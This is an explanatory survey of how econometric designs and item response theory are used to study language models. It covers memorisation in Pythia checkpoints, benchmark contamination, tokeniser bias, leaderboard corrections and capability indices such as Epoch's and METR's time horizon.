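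The best method also depends on the task. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared methods on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. If a developer releases only a model's final weights, as with Llama, outsiders can apply MAGIC to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training. If intermediate versions of a model are available, researchers can use difference-in-differences, an econometric design that requires no retraining, to estimate how much the model memorised.

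## Econometric designs: estimating the effects of training without retraining

Economists see each person or country in only one condition, so they look for a comparison group to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Developers of large models are in a similar position because they train each model only once, on one dataset and with one vocabulary. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often cannot afford to retrain a model for every data mixture they are considering, so they rely on rules of thumb or small-scale experiments.

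### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) uses this design to study the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, with occupations highly exposed to language models as the treated group and occupations with low exposure as the control group. The estimated effect is the treated group's change minus the control group's. This subtraction removes lasting differences between occupations, which would bias a comparison made only after the launch. It also removes economic changes that affected both groups equally, which would bias a before-and-after comparison of the exposed occupations alone.

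The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe how the treated group would have changed without the treatment, so economists usually check whether the two groups were diverging before it, as the ChatGPT study does.

Suppose a researcher has two checkpoints of a language model (copies saved during training). Between them, the model trains on a set of texts, and its average log-likelihood for those texts (the logarithm of the probability it gives them) rises by 0.8. The log-likelihood of comparable texts that it never trains on rises by 0.2, because the model is getting better at language in general. The estimated effect of training on the texts is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which makes a text about 1.8 times as probable. If the model was already learning that kind of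 text faster, and the trained texts would have gained 0.5 without being in the training data, the true effect would be 0.3.

### How much the Pythia models memorise

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) uses this design to measure memorisation, defined as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. Other researchers count a text as memorised if the model can continue it word for word from its opening, but that test doesn't account for the model's ability to complete some short or simple texts without having seen them. Influence functions can estimate the same effect as the design used here, but they assume that training has reached an optimum, so they cannot track memorisation during training.

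If a model trains on a group of texts at step g, the estimate at a later checkpoint c is

effect(g, c) = [ Y(c, trained) − Y(g−1, trained) ] − [ Y(c, unseen) − Y(g−1, unseen) ],

where Y is the average log-likelihood of the trained or unseen texts at that checkpoint.

Lesci and colleagues applied the formula to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same texts in the same order and released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The researchers sampled about 14,300 sequences from the training data and 2,000 from a validation set not used in training, and ran the analysis on a server with one graphics processor. Because the checkpoints were so far apart, they grouped together all the sequences that a model trained on between one checkpoint and the next. Even their estimates of "instantaneous" memorisation therefore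 use measurements taken, on average, about 500 steps after the model trained on the text, and may include some forgetting.

Calculating the effect for every group at every checkpoint produces a table that they call a memorisation profile. Each row follows one group of texts through the rest of training. The profiles cover the first pass through the data and show several patterns:

- The immediate effect was larger for texts that the model read earlier in training. It tended to rise and fall with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
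- Models forgot much of what they had memorised. By the end of the pass, many groups had no statistically significant effect left, and the most recent groups had the largest.
- Larger models memorised more and retained it better. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. Where an effect did last, it levelled off after about 25,000 steps.
- The profile of the 12-billion-parameter model was predictable from that of a model with 410 million parameters, but less so from the two smallest models, which may have trained unstably.

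Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early updates overwrite what the model learned from previous texts, while small late ones leave it in place. They advise developers to put texts that a model should learn from but not memorise early in the training data. An earlier study of Pythia found that a text's position made no difference. Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different measures and statistics. When they switched to counting how often the model's top guess for the next token was right, most of the immediate effects in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared. A small rise in a text's probability need not make the model any more likely to reproduce it.

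The argument for parallel trends relies on how Pythia's developers prepared the data. If training and validation texts come from the same source, and random shuffling decides when the model reads each one, the two groups should follow the same trend on average. Economists can rarely defend the assumption this strongly. The same argument would even justify a simpler estimate, the gap between trained and unseen texts at a single checkpoint. But the developers removed duplicates from the training data and not from the validation set, so the groups may differ. Difference-in-differences remains valid if that difference is constant, but not if the model improves faster on one group than on the other.

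The design is also usually more precise, because some texts are much easier to predict than others and subtracting a text's earlier score removes most of that variation. By the paper's formula, the variance is a fifth of the simpler estimate's if earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.9.

The result is an average over a group of texts. A novelist cannot use it to find out whether a model memorised her book, because her book may be far from typical of the group.

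### When training changes the comparison group

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) used difference-in-differences to study contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. They took 200 questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fine-tuned four small models on 100 of them chosen at random, and kept the other 100 as controls. Since they trained the models themselves, they used the design to remove the side effects of fine-tuning, such as a nine-point fall in a model's accuracy on the control questions in one run.

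The table shows how much exposure raised accuracy relative to the controls, in percentage points, averaged over four runs of each model.

| Model | On the leaked wording | On paraphrases the model never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 |

Auditors often look for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. Here, that comparison would have detected only 6 of the 25 points, because an estimated 76 percent carried over to paraphrases. The 95 percent interval for that share runs from 50 to 113 percent, so how much the comparison misses is uncertain.

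The figures are relative to accuracy on the control questions, which can also change. OLMo's accuracy on those questions fell by 34 points in one run, so much of its 46-point effect comes from a decline that the leaked questions did not share.

Economists also assume that treating one unit does not affect the others. Another of Opoku and Banahene's experiments shows how this assumption can fail. They trained a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, either on leaked questions or on other arithmetic problems. The leak raised the model's advantage on original wordings over paraphrases by 2.0 points. But in the models trained on the leaked questions, this advantage was no larger for those questions than for the rest of the benchmark. These models had apparently learned the style of the whole benchmark. Anyone who used the unleaked questions as controls would have found no effect.

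Whether such a spillover is an error depends on the estimand. The Pythia study counts a benefit that extends to unseen texts as general learning, and its design is meant to subtract it. But an auditor who wants to know how much a leak inflated a benchmark score needs to include that benefit.

### Regression discontinuity and the tokeniser's cutoff

Suppose every student who scores at least 80 on a test receives a scholarship. Students who score 79 and 80 are much alike, so a researcher can plot later earnings against test scores and attribute a sudden jump at 80 to the scholarship. This is a regression discontinuity design, which the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced in 1960 and economists later adopted. It assumes that, without the scholarship, earnings would vary smoothly with scores around 80. The assumption fails if some other benefit also starts at 80,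 or if students just below the line can get their scores raised.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found a similar cutoff in tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A common type starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. The order in which it adds the pieces is a ranking, and the vocabulary size is the cutoff. If "hello" makes the cutoff, the model always receives it as one token; otherwise, it might receive "he" and "llo".

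A perfect language model would give the characters h-e-l-l-o the same probability either way. To find out how far real models depart from this, the researchers could not simply compare word pieces inside and outside the vocabulary, because those inside are generally more common. They fitted a regression to a window of 5,000 word pieces around the cutoff:

Y = α + β × (rank / 1,000) + ψ × W.

Y is the average log-probability the model gives to a piece's characters where they occur in text, and W is 1 if the piece is in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β captures the gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff.

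The method requires knowing which pieces would have been added to the vocabulary next, and developers rarely publish this. Lesci and colleagues therefore built a tokeniser with 320,000 pieces, cut its vocabulary off at several sizes, and trained their own models. They did not have to train a second model with a particular piece removed.

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, the average log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for pieces in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside it. This gap of 2.88 means that being in the vocabulary made the same characters about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The gap dropped sharply early in training but then slowly grew, even though a perfect model would have no gap.

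When the researchers varied the window, the estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 pieces but settled with at least 1,000 on each side. Replacing the straight line with more flexible curves gave similar results. The researchers also excluded pieces contained in larger ones, because adding "hello" to the vocabulary changes how often the model sees "he". A common threat to this design is that subjects can change their own rank, as a student might by retaking a test, but this does not apply to word pieces.

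The estimate applies to word pieces near the cutoff, here those ranked around 32,000th, so it does not show what would happen if the vocabulary lost a common word such as "because". It is also an average, so the effect on a particular piece may be larger or smaller. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the estimate may hold further from the cutoff because the fitted lines are almost flat, but they found a smaller effect when they set the cutoff at about 8,000, where the pieces are more common. They also suggest that the bias may harm languages whose words tokenisers split into many pieces, but they tested only English.

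### Training dates as a natural experiment

A model's training data ends on a certain date, so the model has probably not seen anything published later. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) treats this cutoff as a natural experiment, comparing how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo perform on benchmark problems released before and after the models' cutoff dates. If a model does worse on the later problems, the earlier ones may have contaminated its training data, or the later ones may be harder.

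Comparing different models on the same benchmark avoids that difficulty but requires a comparable group of models that could not have trained on the benchmark. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to use models too old to have done so. In a dataset of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough. A larger dataset of 69 models had a few, but they were too much weaker than the newer models to be comparable. On GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure was +1.72 when every question counted equally and −0.78 when questions with more precise estimates counted more. This change of sign suggests that the comparison is not measuring contamination.

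Xiao and Cheng got a stable estimate only with a benchmark released midway through the period, so that older and newer models overlapped in ability. They then stopped using dates and compared original questions with paraphrases. This avoids differences between models but has the limitation that Opoku and Banahene measured.

### Instrumental variables, double machine learning and synthetic controls

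Researchers have used other econometric designs much less. Angrist and Krueger used season of birth as an instrumental variable in their study of schooling. An instrument must change the treatment, and it must affect the outcome only through the treatment, a requirement called the exclusion condition. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) mentions one attempt to apply the idea to language models. Xia and colleagues (2024) used a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, as an instrument to try to remove confounding when training a model on human preferences. The exclusion condition is hard to defend in this case because a reward model learns from human judgements and may share their biases. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) instead uses language models to propose instruments for studies in other fields.

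Double machine learning has a clearer use in evaluation. Some leaderboards rank models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Suppose model A beats model B on 80 percent of easy prompts and 40 percent of hard ones, and half of all prompts are easy. A's true win rate is 60 percent. But if nine out of ten votes are on easy prompts, A wins 76 percent of the votes.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, correct for this using two predictions for each prompt: which model will win, and how likely people are to vote. For a simple win rate, the corrected estimate averages the following over all prompts:

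predicted result + (actual result − predicted result) / (probability of a vote).

The second term is zero for prompts without a vote. If the first prediction wrongly gives A a 70 percent chance on hard prompts, actual results there will average 30 points lower. Dividing by the low probability of a vote gives the few votes on hard prompts enough weight to bring the estimate back to 60 percent. The predictor can be another language model acting as a judge, because the votes correct its errors.

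The method assumes that every pair of models has some chance of receiving a vote on every kind of prompt, and that, for a given prompt, whether people vote is unrelated to which answer they prefer. The second assumption would fail if people tended to skip voting when they saw little difference between the answers, because ties would then be missing from the data.

This corrects comparisons between finished models and does not estimate the effects of training. For training, Frauen and colleagues suggest, as future research, using the proportions of different data sources as the treatment and predicting performance from them. They describe causal methods as "underrepresented" in the development of language models.

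There appear to be no published applications of synthetic controls to a model's internal parts or its training. The method estimates what would have happened to a treated unit without the treatment by combining several untreated units, with weights chosen to match the treated unit's past. Economists used it to estimate how a regional economy would have grown without terrorism. It relies on the principle that "similar units behave similarly" (*A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data*, 2025). *Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (2025) applies the method to events described in text, to judge whether one caused another. Studying a change in one model's training this way would require many similar models with long records from before the change, and few developers publish such records.

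### When a direct intervention is possible

These designs all substitute for an experiment, but a researcher can usually run the experiment itself inside a trained network. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) first looks for internal features associated with successful reasoning, which it treats only as candidates. It then tests them by changing the activations while the model runs and comparing the effect with that of random features. An instrument or a control group found in observational data would add nothing to that test.

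For this reason, Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers only to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They explicitly do not ask them to adopt instrumental variables or regression discontinuity. The tokeniser study largely meets these requests. It states that outcomes must vary smoothly around the cutoff, and reports what happens when the window and the shape of the curve change.

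However, changing a trained model does not always show what different training would have done. For example, giving a model "he" and "llo" in place of "hello" would not show what it would have learned with a different vocabulary, because a model with "hello" in its vocabulary was rarely given the word split that way during training.

A developer who controls the training run can do better by randomising within it. A single run includes millions of texts and thousands of word pieces. She can hold back a random sample of texts, or leave out random word pieces near the cutoff, and compare them with the rest. She then doesn't need to assume that trends are parallel or that outcomes vary smoothly with rank, although spillovers could still bias the comparison. Leaving out random word pieces would also directly test the 17-fold estimate and be affordable in a model with 57 million parameters.

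Outside researchers need the econometric designs more than developers do, but can apply them only to what developers release. Lesci and colleagues could study memorisation in Pythia because its developers had published the checkpoints and the order of the training data.

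## Item response theory: placing models and test questions on one scale

A benchmark score depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose Anna gets 80 percent on an easy exam and Ben gets 60 percent on a hard one. The scores alone don't show who knows more. Item response theory (IRT) has roots in educational testing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, explains that IRT lets examiners compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. Epoch AI uses it because AI models seldom all take the same tests either.

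Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither benchmark could show which model in its pair is more capable.

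### The formula

The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The test-taker's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b, are on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger test-takers. If a question has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, test-takers with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 answer correctly 50, 82 and 95 percent of the time. Lowering the discrimination to 0.5 changes those rates to 50, 62 and 73 percent.

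In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, every question has the same discrimination. If that discrimination is 1, ability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. To compare Anna and Ben, we assume that each exam's questions are equally difficult, and that a third group of students sat both exams, scoring 73 percent on the easy one and 27 percent on the hard one. Their log-odds were 1 and −1, so the hard exam is 2 units more difficult. If we set the easy exam's difficulty at −1 and the hard exam's at 1, Anna's ability is −1 + ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.39, and Ben's is 1 + ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.41. Ben is the stronger student, and the model predicts that he would have scored 92 percent on Anna's exam.

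Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. The answers don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Analysts set both by convention, for example by scaling the test-takers' abilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

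Two further parameters allow for guesses and slips:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The floor, c, is the success rate of a very weak test-taker, typically about 0.25 on a question with four options. The ceiling, d, is the success rate of a very strong test-taker, who may still make careless mistakes. With a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 0.95, the success rates on the first question become 60, 82 and 92 percent.

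All these versions assume that one number describes a test-taker's ability, and that once this number is known, her answer to one question does not help predict her answer to another. They also assume that the curve has the right shape.

### Ratings from paired comparisons

Chess players have a similar problem to Anna and Ben, since they face different opponents. The Elo system gives each player a rating S and predicts that

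P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S(B) − S(A))/400)).

As Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability*, the Elo formula is the one-parameter model in different units, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. A 100-point lead gives a 64 percent chance of winning, whatever the two ratings are. When draws count as half a win, the formula predicts the average score instead of the chance of winning.

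Elo ratings are a rescaled form of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength s and predicts that A beats B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Doubling a player's strength doubles her odds against every opponent. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to ten times the strength.

Leaderboards where people choose between two models' answers can use the same mathematics. They need a steady supply of votes, and a single rating per model cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

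### Choosing fewer questions

John Lalor and colleagues brought IRT to language processing in 2016 to identify uninformative questions in datasets. By 2019 they could estimate IRT parameters from the answers of many AI models instead of people. Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues applied IRT to leaderboards in 2021, noting that evaluation examples "are not equally informative".

In the two-parameter model, the information a question provides about a test-taker is a² × P × (1 − P). For the question with a discrimination of 1.5, this is 0.56 at an ability of 0 but only 0.10 at an ability of 2, because the stronger test-taker will almost certainly get it right. An evaluator can therefore save money by dropping questions that are much too easy or too hard. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) selects a small set of questions in advance, while *Fluid Benchmarking* (2025) adapts the selection to each model's ability.

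In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how closely model rankings based on half of a benchmark's questions match those based on all of them. They used two translated benchmarks, MGSM (mathematics) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They chose the most informative half of the questions using results from four fifths of their models, then ranked the remaining models on the short and full versions. The table shows the median correlation between the two rankings within a language, and the approximate correlation when the half is chosen at random.

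| Method of choosing questions | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| One-parameter model | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| Three-parameter model (with a guessing floor) | 0.951 | 0.691 |

On MGSM, choosing questions at random works almost as well as any other method. On Global MMLU, the simplest item response model does best and the most complex does no better than chance. Dhar and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the discrimination parameter. The perfect score calls for some caution because they split Global MMLU by subject area, which left about 33 questions in each half. A test that short can reproduce the full ranking only if the omitted questions hardly separate the language models.

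IRT may not be necessary for choosing test questions. When Dhar and colleagues chose questions in one language and tested models in another, selecting by each question's average success rate worked about as well as using the one-parameter IRT model.

### Finding wrong answer keys

Stronger models match a question's answer key more often than weaker models when the key is right, and less often when it is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this difference to check the answer keys of 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of several responses to a prompt, and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

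They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 questions on which stronger models generally did better. Keeping those abilities fixed, they fitted a curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with it set to 0. A ceiling of 0 means that a sufficiently strong model would never match the answer key. They flagged the questions where a ceiling of 0 fitted the answers better, and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

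Estimating the ceiling directly is less reliable. For one question with a wrong answer key, the software estimated a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though a curve falling to 0 fitted the answers better.

Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions. By their reference labels, 81 percent of these had a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3 percent of unflagged questions. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95 percent of the top 200 had a wrong key. In one of these, the response marked as best claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings under Japanese business etiquette.

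Many errors came from how developers built the benchmarks. Some developers had copied mistakes from older datasets. RM-Bench, which tests reward models, pairs a sound response with one containing a deliberate error, but the sound response is sometimes so brief that the flawed one is more useful. Land and Bikel flagged 32 percent of RM-Bench's hardest chat questions, but less than 1 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

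The 95 percent figure relies on labels from GPT-5.4, which Land and Bikel had weigh the judgements of several strong models because checking every question by hand was impractical. These labels are not an independent check, because the method itself flags questions on which strong models reject the key. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the data barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out a mistake that many models share. If weak models guess at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the method will flag a correct key. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the ranking to decide which questions people should review.

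A simpler method ranks questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, and 91.5 percent of its top 200 flags were correct. Most of the signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and the ceiling parameter adds a modest improvement. Both methods need a varied group of models. When Land and Bikel used only seven models, the share of correct flags in their method's top 100 fell from 98 to 71 percent.

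The flagged questions can also expose unusual models. One highly ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 percent of the suspect answer keys, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's labels or tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone don't show which.

### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies IRT to whole benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as if it were one question, and a model's score as the probability of answering it:

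score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairs, but models that took several benchmarks connect the rest, just as the students who sat both exams connected Anna and Ben.

Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch has since rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150, and it now draws on 41 benchmarks. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro (ProPakistani, 2026).

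METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. It times people on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α),

where t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 4 hours and the slope α is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. This is the two-parameter formula with the logarithm of time as the scale, except that the slope belongs to the model and METR measures each task's difficulty directly, by timing people.

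METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By August 2026, Lewis was using figures of 4 hours 53 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 11 hours 59 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. METR stresses that a horizon describes how much human work a model can replace at a 50 percent success rate, not how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

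Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. The scores of the most capable models were rising by about 0.55 units a year, which, by their conversion formula, corresponds to a time horizon that doubles roughly every four months. Linear growth in the score therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

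### What fixes the size of a unit

Lewis argues that the data cannot determine which chart shows AI capability correctly. Claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer. In IRT, the assumed curve determines the size of the intervals. The logistic curve makes the step from 27 to 50 percent worth one unit and the step from 50 to 88 percent worth two.

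The two kinds of chess rating show why this matters. Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, and all three attempt a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Ability, as in Elo | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strength, as in Bradley-Terry | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second. Both scales give the same prediction for every question, so no set of answers could be evidence for one over the other.

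Data can sometimes rule out a curve. Chess organisations, for example, used to assume that performances follow a bell curve, but switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. AI benchmarks have too little reliable data at the extremes to test curves this way. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a sloping straight line that becomes flat at both ends, the replacement explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 percent for the logistic.

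He considers the choice between such curves a minor problem, since it would not change the broad trend. A bigger problem is that the index assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, including ones as different as chess puzzles and science questions. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

This assumption affects the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Both the index and the time horizon show the speed-up, but they may share a flaw, so one may not confirm the other. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. METR's tasks combine a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks, and progress speeds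 up at about the point where the short ones run out. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the pattern would look the same if progress really had accelerated and the index had correctly allowed for steeper benchmarks.

His clearest evidence that one curve does not fit all of METR's tasks comes from Opus 4.6, which failed some of the short ones. Changing those failures to passes lowers its time horizon by about 25 percent, although a measure of ability should not fall when a model gets more answers right. The time horizon falls because the edited results fit a steeper curve, which crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

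Lewis also objects to treating hours as units of capability. Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more to the horizon (426 minutes) than all previous progress in AI combined. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in hours. The hours also depend on whom METR times. On some tasks from the maintenance of METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the times.

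Epoch AI maintains that its index is linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, although other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. An early result fits this poorly. In the original analysis, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had been more impressed by the earlier one. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, and that their data on older models was too limited. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* includes a more cautious defence: if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show it as linear.

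In the comments on *General capability*, one reader replied to Lewis that temperature was not simple either, since different kinds of thermometer agree only at the points where people calibrate them to match. Engineers manage by building models that predict a practical outcome from a measurement and continually checking them. Another reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. Lewis had suggested that economic measures such as revenue may be the least bad summary of progress, because money has a meaning of its own. The same reader agreed that revenue is a good number, but noted that extrapolating its current trend would give Anthropic as much revenue as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

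The Rasch model is a partial answer. It assumes that all questions have the same discrimination, so one unit of ability changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every question. Lewis accepts this but replies that such a unit would measure success at answering the questions, which may not be proportional to the ability people care about. The Epoch index doesn't meet the Rasch assumption anyway, because its benchmarks differ in discrimination.

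Lewis's objection leaves much of the practical value of these measures intact. Changing the scale does not change the order of the models or their predicted scores on a benchmark. It also does not change the date on which the best model first reached a given level, so someone can still say that one laboratory is five months behind another. But a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the scale, and anyone who makes it has to defend the choice of scale separately.

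### Whether one number is enough

The assumption that each model has a single ability is roughly right. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks in the same category. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. There are also consistent exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

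Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested the assumption of a single ability on 1,000 openly available models and all 14,042 questions in MMLU. They estimated one ability for science, technology and mathematics and another for the remaining subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but a statistical model that included both predicted new answers better than one with a single ability. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes separable abilities. The correlation is high enough that a single score loses little for most purposes, but small differences matter at the top of a ranking. The top 50 models by overall score leave out about 22 percent of the top 50 in science and mathematics, though chance would produce some mismatch between the rankings from any two tests.

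Studies disagree about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* lists a 2023 study that found three, another from the same year that found only one, and a 2025 analysis by Epoch that found two. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models researchers tested. The number is therefore specific to the models and tests used, and may change with the next generation of models.

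### Related models and related questions

Examiners can calibrate a question on thousands of students who learned separately, but AI models often share training data, and many are modified copies of one another. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. When they split the models at random into two groups of 500, the two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.992. This shows that they had enough data for that population. It does not show that the estimates would hold for a new family, because both groups contained models from the same families.

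Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. They acknowledge that their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent test-takers, which makes their results less certain than the calculations imply.

Questions can be related too. MMLU's questions were written in blocks by subject, and Paquin and Jain estimate that for some purposes the effective sample size is closer to the 57 subjects than to the 14,042 questions. Clustered standard errors address the same problem in ordinary benchmark scores.

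Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in its answer but does not add another test-taker. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, propose getting more information from each model by using, when available, the probability it assigns to the correct option instead of only whether its chosen option was right. In simulations, adding models that report probabilities improved the estimates for questions more efficiently than adding models with only right or wrong answers. But many companies do not release these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering may not have a usable one. The method still assumes that different models respond independently.

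### The same questions in other languages

If a question's parameters describe the question itself, translating it should not change them. Dhar and colleagues tested this with about 100 language models, on MGSM in 11 languages and Global MMLU in seven. They ranked the questions by each parameter and measured how similar the rankings were across languages, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an identical order. For MGSM, agreement was 0.54 for difficulty in the one-parameter IRT model but 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Within each language, estimates from separate groups of language models agreed well, so noise does not explain the difference.

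Some languages are harder for the models overall. A uniform increase in difficulty would not matter, so Dhar and colleagues corrected for it by using the most stable quarter of the questions as a common reference. After this correction, an average of 48 percent of the remaining MGSM questions and 32 percent of the remaining Global MMLU questions were still significantly easier or harder than in English. For a model whose ability matched an affected question's difficulty, the shift was equivalent to a change of about 38 percentage points in its success rate. Psychologists call this differential item functioning and look for it when they translate exams.

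The effect was largest for languages distant from English. In Swahili, 69 percent of the Global MMLU questions shifted. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better in these languages.

These shifts limit the use of shortened benchmarks across languages. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the MGSM questions in one language and used them to rank new models in another. The median correlation with the full ranking was still about 0.95. For Global MMLU, it was 0.88 with the one-parameter model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. The extra parameters described the original language's answers better but made the selected questions less useful for ranking models in the other languages.

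## Construct validity and the use of human psychological tests on models

Item response theory can place models and questions on one scale, but it can't establish what the scale measures. A benchmark for reasoning might mostly measure recall of memorised facts, and a good statistical fit would not reveal this. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as extraversion, which nobody can observe directly, so there is no true value to check a questionnaire against.

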